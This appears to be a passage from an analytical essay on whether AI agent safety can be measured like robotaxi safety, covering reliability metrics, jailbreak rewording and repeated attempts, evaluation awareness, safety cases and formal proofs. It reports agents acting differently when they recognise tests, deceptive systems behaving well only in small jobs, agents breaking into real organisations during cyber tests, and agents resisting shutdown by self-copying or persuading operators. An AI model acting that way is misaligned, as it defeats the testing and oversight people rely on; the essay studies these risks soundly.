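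A simulated session can look realistic but omit the rare server error that would have led the agent to do something destructive. Simulated GPT-5.4 sessions showed rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real sessions, but reproducing a known model's behaviour is easier than forecasting a new model's.

Simulations are still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to concentrate on risky conversations, but haven't yet done so.

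New abilities can also cause failures that old conversations don't trigger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access.

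### Repeating the same task

An agent's average success rate says little about how predictable it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that look beyond it. The simplest, outcome consistency, requires running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other has an even chance on every task and scores close to 0 if there are enough runs. The first is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

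Other measures record whether the agent takes similar steps each time, copes with a tool that stops responding, and succeeds as often when someone rewords the instructions. Another measure compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases, although the models had become much more capable.

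An agent that makes the same harmful mistake every time is perfectly consistent, so safety needs its own score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent with a serious violation in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent with a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average, and it gives a serious violation only four times the weight of a minor one.

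### Nobody knows the future mix of tasks

Every forecast above applies to a particular mix of queries or tasks. Open-ended agents have no agreed mix, and a better model may attract new kinds of work. A developer can still say which users a forecast covers, base it on their latest activity and revise it soon after release. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, rates varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to base forecasts on recent conversations.

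Outside researchers can't usually see such data, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were up to three years old, and it means outsiders could roughly check a company's claims about its chatbot. No similar evidence yet shows that public data would work for agents.

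### Attackers choose the worst wording

Unlike ordinary users, attackers search for the wording that makes a model fail. Angell and colleagues had one model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. One question asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated chance that Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, would answer it harmfully was about five in a trillion. For the worst rewording, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high.

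The first of those estimates is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but many other questions showed large differences too. An attacker can also ask repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 78% after 1,000 attempts. The average risk over all wordings is of little use here, because the attacker needs only the riskiest wording.

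Road traffic is not usually hostile in this way. Other drivers rarely want a collision, and nobody can try the same manoeuvre on the same car a thousand times in an afternoon and use only the one that works.

For attacks, estimating what a specified attacker could achieve makes more sense than looking for a single rate of harm. Testers could estimate the chance that someone with a known attack program and 1,000 attempts gets a harmful answer, and Jones and colleagues' method could extend that estimate to 100,000 attempts. But they studied attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies, and a sample of known attacks can't give the success rate of an attack invented later. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities after release, which might give developers some warning before an attack succeeds.

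### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2. Their tests included a set for scheming, or secretly pursuing unauthorised goals, from research that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. The table compares tests for misaligned behaviour with real ChatGPT conversations.

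| Sign of awareness | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2's written reasoning says that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers how others are overseeing or grading it | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that a model can recognise the tests when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question, but not that it noticed without being asked. The second row comes closer to measuring how often a model notices unasked, but may be too low, since a model could notice and not write it down.

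If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more testing won't correct the measured rate of harm. Suppose a model causes harm in one real task in 1,000, recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will measure a rate of about one in 10,000, however many tests they run. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take more risks than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations after being told in their instructions that their surroundings were simulated.

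Cars have no close parallel. A driving system reacts to the objects around it, and it handles a pedestrian dummy only as an object to avoid. Engineers can deliberately program a car to recognize tests, as Volkswagen's did to reduce diesel emissions during official tests. But language models can learn what AI tests look like from their training text without anyone intending it.

Replaying real conversations greatly reduces the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, all three signs of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. But replay only works for situations that users have already created, and nobody has a collection of real conversations in which an agent could have caused a catastrophe. Testers have to stage those situations, which makes them much easier to recognise as tests.

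### Safety cases for AI

Car developers use a safety case to combine different kinds of evidence, and researchers have begun to adapt this approach for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as "nascent" and trace the idea to older safety-critical industries. AI developers can borrow the safety case's basic form of claims, evidence and stated assumptions.

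Some of the claims in such a case would rest on frequencies and others on argument. Here is how part of a safety case might look for an agent that pays invoices:

| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It sends fewer than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account | 30,000 independent test payments without an error | Frequency |
| It can't pay more than $500 without a person's approval | Inspection and testing of the payment software | Argument from the design |
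| The test invoices resemble the customers' invoices | Comparison with recent invoices, and reasons to expect few changes | Both |
| It behaves the same way outside tests | Replayed sessions and measurements of awareness | Mostly argument |

The second claim is valuable because it limits the harm regardless of the agent's error rate. If the software also allows no more than 100 unapproved payments a day, the agent can't misdirect more than $50,000 daily. These limits resemble the simple subsystem for stopping a car that Zhao and colleagues suggested as a source of initial confidence. But they hold only if the agent has no other way to move money, such as changing a supplier's bank details before a person approves a large payment. Testing the agent on thousands of ordinary invoices might never reveal that route, but an engineer could find it in an afternoon by examining the agent's permissions.

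Doubts about the argument also limit how low a rate the whole case can support. Suppose the tests and the design imply one serious harm per million tasks, but there is a 1% chance that a key assumption is wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000. The expected rate is then about 11 per million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the assumption is wrong. More tests that rely on the same assumption would hardly change that figure, so checking the assumption would be more useful.

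The same issue arises before a model exists. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The smaller runs could provide measured rates of misbehaviour, but anyone relying on them had to argue that the rates would stay as low in the larger run.

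## Is it narrowness that makes driving measurable?

A robotaxi does one job, whereas an open-ended agent may get a different one every hour. This difference seems to explain why researchers can measure the safety of one but not the other. In steps, the argument is:

1. Driving meets the six conditions for a predictive rate, at least roughly.
2. It meets them because driving is a narrow task.
3. Open-ended agents have no such narrow task, and they fail the conditions.
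4. Developers can therefore verify narrow systems in a way that they can't verify general agents.

Waymo's record supports the claim about driving, at least for injuries on city streets, and agents as companies use them today do badly on most of the conditions. But the conclusion also depends on narrowness being the reason driving is measurable. If there are other reasons, some narrow systems may be impossible to measure and some general ones may be easy to measure.

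### Advocates of narrower AI

The best-known advocates of narrower AI each hold part of this argument. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants developers to build controllable tools instead of AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says that autonomous systems need a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. But the tools he has in mind can be quite general, as long as people control them.

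The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group Aguirre co-founded, published *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* in 2025. It proposes rules based on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one would need a safety audit, a system with two would need a numerical upper limit on its risk of major harm, and a system with all three would need a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.

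The institute classes driverless cars as autonomous but not general. A car that drives as well as an expert would presumably also count as intelligent, so it would need a number. But o3, an older OpenAI model that the institute rates as general and intelligent, would need one too. The proposal therefore assumes that a company can produce a number for some general systems, at least if they don't act on their own.

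In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He prefers to think of AI systems as services that do tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources", as he put it in a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name. Failure is easier to specify for a service with a defined task, although a bounded task can still have consequences that nobody can count.

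Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, are more optimistic about general systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect these systems to earn trust much as driverless cars did, by proving reliable in less important work before people give them more important work.

### Which conditions does narrowness help with?

Narrowness clearly helps with two of the six conditions. One mile of driving resembles another much more than a file search resembles a bank transfer, so risk follows exposure more closely for cars than for agents. A developer who limits a car to certain streets and weather can also test it in conditions close to those it will be used in.

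The other four conditions depend much less on narrowness. Crashes can be counted because they leave dents and injuries, and because police, insurers and regulators already record them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is fairly easy to trace a transport accident to a faulty product, and that societies have had over a century to develop transport safety standards.

A human benchmark exists because millions of people drive. Landing a probe on an asteroid is at least as narrow a task as driving, but there are far too few landings to provide a benchmark. Stability depends on how often a company changes its software, and independence depends on how many machines run it, because even a narrow program copied into 3,000 cars has the same faults in all of them.

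Driving is not obviously narrow, either. Aguirre calls it only "nominally" narrow, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. It has to cope with floods, school buses and patrol cars, and nobody can list everything else it might meet.

A car is narrow in its range of actions. It can steer, change speed, signal and do little else, so most of the harm it can cause comes from hitting something or getting in the way. An agent with a web browser and a bank account can cause many more kinds of harm. This makes agents harder to measure, but an agent's owner can narrow its range of actions, for example by removing its access to the bank account.

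### Narrow systems without a usable rate

Biological design tools are AI programs that propose new proteins or other molecules. Engineers can measure how often a proposed protein folds into the intended shape, but the main worry is that someone will use such a tool to design a weapon. Suppose legitimate laboratories request a million designs and none causes harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three harmful designs per million, but only for requests like theirs. A malicious user would choose requests aimed at causing harm and might need only one to succeed.

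The Future of Life Institute gives AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as its example of a system that needs only an audit. It is sensible not to require a number, since nobody could supply a meaningful one for misuse. But one of the narrowest systems in the scheme therefore gets no quantitative guarantee.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan favour placing defences later on the path to harm, such as screening orders for synthetic biological material. Screening is easier to measure than the design tool, because a regulator could place test orders and count how many get through.

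A missile-warning system has an even narrower task, which is to detect whether an attack is under way. Its most important failures are missing a real nuclear attack and reporting one that isn't happening. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so the system has had no opportunity to miss one. False alarms can be counted, but 30 years without a serious one would show, at 95% confidence, only that they happen less than once every ten years on average, which is a poor guarantee if a false alarm could start a war.

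The programs that choose posts for social-media feeds are narrow too. People blame them for many social ills, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attributing harm to them is extremely hard and that the research remains contested. To calculate a rate of harm per post, a company can count every post its program shows, but it has no agreed way to count the harms.

Narrowness doesn't ensure that a test predicts performance in use either. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Hospitals could measure the tool's performance by counting the cases it missed, but Epic's tests had overstated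 that performance.

### General systems with a rate for one job

A coding agent can write almost any kind of program, but the company using it can judge it by one kind of failure, a change that somebody later has to undo, or "revert". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share that the company labelled as written by AI rose from near zero to about 90%, while the share that were reverts fell slightly.

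He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They counted changes that were reverts but did not track whether each AI-written change was later undone. A revert also depends on someone noticing the fault, and the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The revert rate could therefore stay steady while the code got worse, much as a disengagement rate could fall because the safety driver had become complacent. The study also mostly covers developers using AI tools, so it provides little evidence about agents working alone.

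A company could estimate the revert rate better by following each AI-written change for, say, 30 days. If 2% were reverted, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 96 reverts, or 4,800 changes. Active developers in the study averaged 44 changes each in April 2026, so about 110 developers would produce enough in a month. Finding a human benchmark would be harder. When AI writes 90% of the changes, few human ones remain for comparison, and people may be keeping the most difficult changes.

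Even within one job, an agent's success rate depends on its mix of tasks. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examines 33,596 changes that coding agents proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Projects accepted 71.5% of them overall, but 82.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% of those from Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers the same number of changes, reports that projects accepted 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes. An agent with those two rates that worked only on bug fixes could raise its overall rate from 64% to 74% by switching half its work to documentation, without getting better at either.

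Customer service has a simpler measure. Suppose an agent decides refund requests, and auditors check a random 500 of its decisions against the company's policy. If they find 10 wrong, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. To get a benchmark, the auditors can check 500 decisions by human staff the same way, without knowing whether the agent or a person made each decision. Counting customers who complain again would take less work but would miss those who give up.

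The table gives a rough judgement of each case against the six conditions.

| System and harm | Countable | Risk follows exposure | Benchmark | Stable system | Test resembles use | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow systems** | | | | | | |
| Robotaxi: injury crashes | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Biological design tool: misuse | Rarely | No | No | Yes | No | No |
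| Missile warning: missed attacks | No cases | No cases | No | Mostly | No | No cases |
| Social-media feed: harm to users | Disputed | Unknown | No | No | Partly | No |
| **General systems in one job** | | | | | | |
| Coding agent: reverted changes | Yes | Partly | Shrinking | No | Yes | Partly |
| Customer-service agent: wrong decisions | By audit | Roughly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Deciding refunds can reasonably be called a narrow job, so the customer-service case could be taken to support the argument from narrowness. But this changes the argument's conclusion, because if only the job has to be narrow, a general model can qualify. It also leaves unexplained why the design tool, the missile warning and the social-media feed, which have narrow jobs too, still have no usable rate.

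### Driving could be tested on the public

A better explanation than narrowness is that society could tolerate the risk of finding out how safe the cars were by letting them drive. Most of the evidence came after deployment, as Waymo built up its rider-only miles largely by running a taxi service.

If the cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, regulators would probably have seen the problem in the injury crashes before anyone died. Based on the national death rate, the cars would have had about a one in ten chance of killing anyone in their first million driverless miles. Based on the injury benchmark for Waymo's cities, they would have had about 38 injury crashes, compared with about four for human drivers over the same distance.

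This worked because a single crash does limited harm, minor crashes are frequent enough to give warning of fatal ones, and the fleet could start small and grow as the evidence improved. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop in which better cars drove in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better cars. The process took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much each round could expand on the last.

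### When one failure is too many

Learning from deployment becomes much harder as the harm from each failure grows. Suppose society will tolerate an average of H deaths a year from some system, and each failure kills D people. The tolerable failure rate is then H/D a year, and by the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the system meets it takes

3D / H

years without a failure. The table compares an invented robotaxi fleet with an invented agent that runs vital infrastructure and could cause a disaster. Both may cause an average of ten deaths a year.

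| | Robotaxi fleet | Infrastructure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per failure | 1 | 100,000 |
| Tolerable failure rate | 10 a year | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Time without failure needed as proof | under 4 months | 30,000 years |
| Average wait for a failure if the system is 1,000 times too dangerous | 53 minutes | 10 years |

The last row matters most. A fleet a thousand times too dangerous would be off the road within a day, but an equally unacceptable agent would have a 37% chance of running for ten years without a failure. By then, people would probably have come to rely on it. Running many copies in test deployments would produce evidence faster, but it would also bring the first disaster sooner.

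Starting with a small deployment doesn't help either if one copy is enough to cause the disaster. Less serious failures might help by giving warning, as injuries do for deaths on the road. RAND's figures imply about 70 reported injuries for every road death. Nobody knows how many unauthorised actions by agents to expect for every disaster, or whether the two would have the same causes.

Some industries can estimate the risk of a failure without waiting for it to happen. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American nuclear plant needs a study estimating its risk of meltdown at below one in a million a year. Counting meltdowns could not show this, since 100 reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without one. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how pumps, valves and other parts can fail together. This works because they know what the parts do and how often they break, but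 nobody has a comparable list of parts for a large neural network.

### Can general systems earn trust gradually?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody hands vital infrastructure to an untested agent. In their example, a robot's owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They believe organisations generally adopt technology this way, though their analysis excludes military AI.

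This is a good reply when small and large failures have similar causes. A company that lets an agent refund up to $20, then $200, then $2,000 will learn a lot at little cost. But the process relies on people deciding how much access the agent has. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration gave agents internet access that nobody had meant to grant.

A deceptive system might also behave well in small jobs and badly in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They may be right, but evaluation awareness makes the problem harder, and a good record in small jobs can't show that developers have solved it.

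They concede more about misuse, accepting in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that adoption will stay slow. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, leading to a profound jump in capabilities. If that happened, a record earned in small jobs would come from a much less capable system than the one in use.

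### Doctors and lawyers are open-ended too

A doctor's work is also open-ended, yet medical boards license doctors without statistically significant evidence about their patients' death rates. The boards rely on examinations, supervised training and the power to revoke a licence. Why should an AI agent have to meet a stricter standard than this?

One reason is that we learn less from a model's exam score than from a person's. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this is very weak evidence that it can practise law. The exam gives more weight to knowledge of the subject, at which language models excel, than to practical skills. People who pass usually also have ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood a question.

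Shared faults and scale also matter. Suppose 1% of newly qualified accountants have a dangerous blind spot, each a different one. Among 10,000 accountants, about 100 will have one, and their profession can find and discipline them over time. If a single model does the work of all 10,000 and has the same 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot, the expected number with a blind spot is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000. An insurer can plan for 100 bad accountants every year much more easily than for a small chance that all 10,000 have the same blind spot.

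Models do have some advantages over people, though. A developer can test a model on a million cases before licensing it, which is impossible with a human candidate, and one correction can reach every copy, as when Waymo corrected its whole fleet after the school-bus violations. A licence for an agent could use these advantages by requiring far more testing than any human examination, an initial limit on the number of copies, and a new test after each major update. It would still work best in jobs where one mistake does limited harm. This is mostly true of human professions too, since a surgeon, for example, operates on one patient at a time.

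### Giving agents measurable jobs

If error rates can be measured for particular jobs, companies could start giving agents only those jobs now. An agent could process refunds or invoices while auditors checked a random sample, and the company would withhold any job for which it couldn't define a wrong result.

Measuring how well an agent does its task is not enough, because the agent can cause harm outside that task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a defined task, a cybersecurity test, but caused harm outside it. A refund agent that could also browse the web and run code might do similar damage even if it decided every refund correctly.

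The owner therefore has to restrict the agent's access as well as its job, for example by giving it only the refund system and a capped budget. Security engineers call this "least privilege", and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it for AI. An agent with so few possible actions is more like a car, because most of the harm it can do takes a few known forms.

The most valuable work may be the hardest to measure. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, but reasonable lawyers disagree about how to prepare a filing, and automating that would change the profession much more. Companies that want to automate such work may be tempted to adopt a poor measure. The company in He and colleagues' study met its target of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer. Meanwhile, the share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell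 from 39% to 21%, a decline the target did not cover.

Measuring agents separately can also miss mistakes that arise when they work together. In a later summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposes that general intelligence could come from flexible systems of services. Suppose ten agents handle an order in turn and each makes one error in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about one order in 100 will go wrong. But the sales agent might write "2 dozen", and the warehouse agent, which expects a number of single items, might send two. Each agent could pass its own audit because neither error rate would include this mistake. The company would also have to measure the whole chain by checking whether customers received what they ordered.

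### Proofs instead of counts

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has some property. For example, an engineer might prove that an agent's payment software never sends more than $500 without approval, rather than only inspecting and testing it. A proof doesn't require exposure, a human benchmark or waiting for a failure, so it is most attractive where a single failure would be catastrophic. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) sets the highest possible standard, that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

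Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), whose work the Future of Life Institute cites, write that such a guarantee needs a model of how the world responds to the AI's actions, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a way to check a proof that the AI avoids those outcomes or keeps their probability below a stated limit. A valid proof can still give false comfort if the model or the specification is wrong. For example, if the model contains no flooded roads, an engineer could prove that a car never drives into deep water, even though the real car might.

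Aguirre says engineers can so far prove simple properties of quite short programs. AI may extend what they can prove. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that AI write conventional programs with proofs that they are correct, and that companies deploy those programs instead of the neural network. He reports that AI succeeds at this 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt need not be dangerous, because a checker can reject any program without a valid proof.

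Many useful agents can't be replaced by a conventional program, but a proven program can still stand between an agent and its tools, as the payment software does. This works for the $500 limit because the rule is easy to state precisely. A rule against deleting any record the company might need is much harder to state, because whether a record might be needed depends on the law, the company's plans and what other copies exist.

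The Future of Life Institute would require proof that the most advanced systems never resist being turned off. Engineers may be able to prove that a switch cuts the power to a particular computer. To prove that an agent never resists, they would also have to define resistance, including whether an agent resists if it copies itself to another computer beforehand or persuades the operator not to press the switch.
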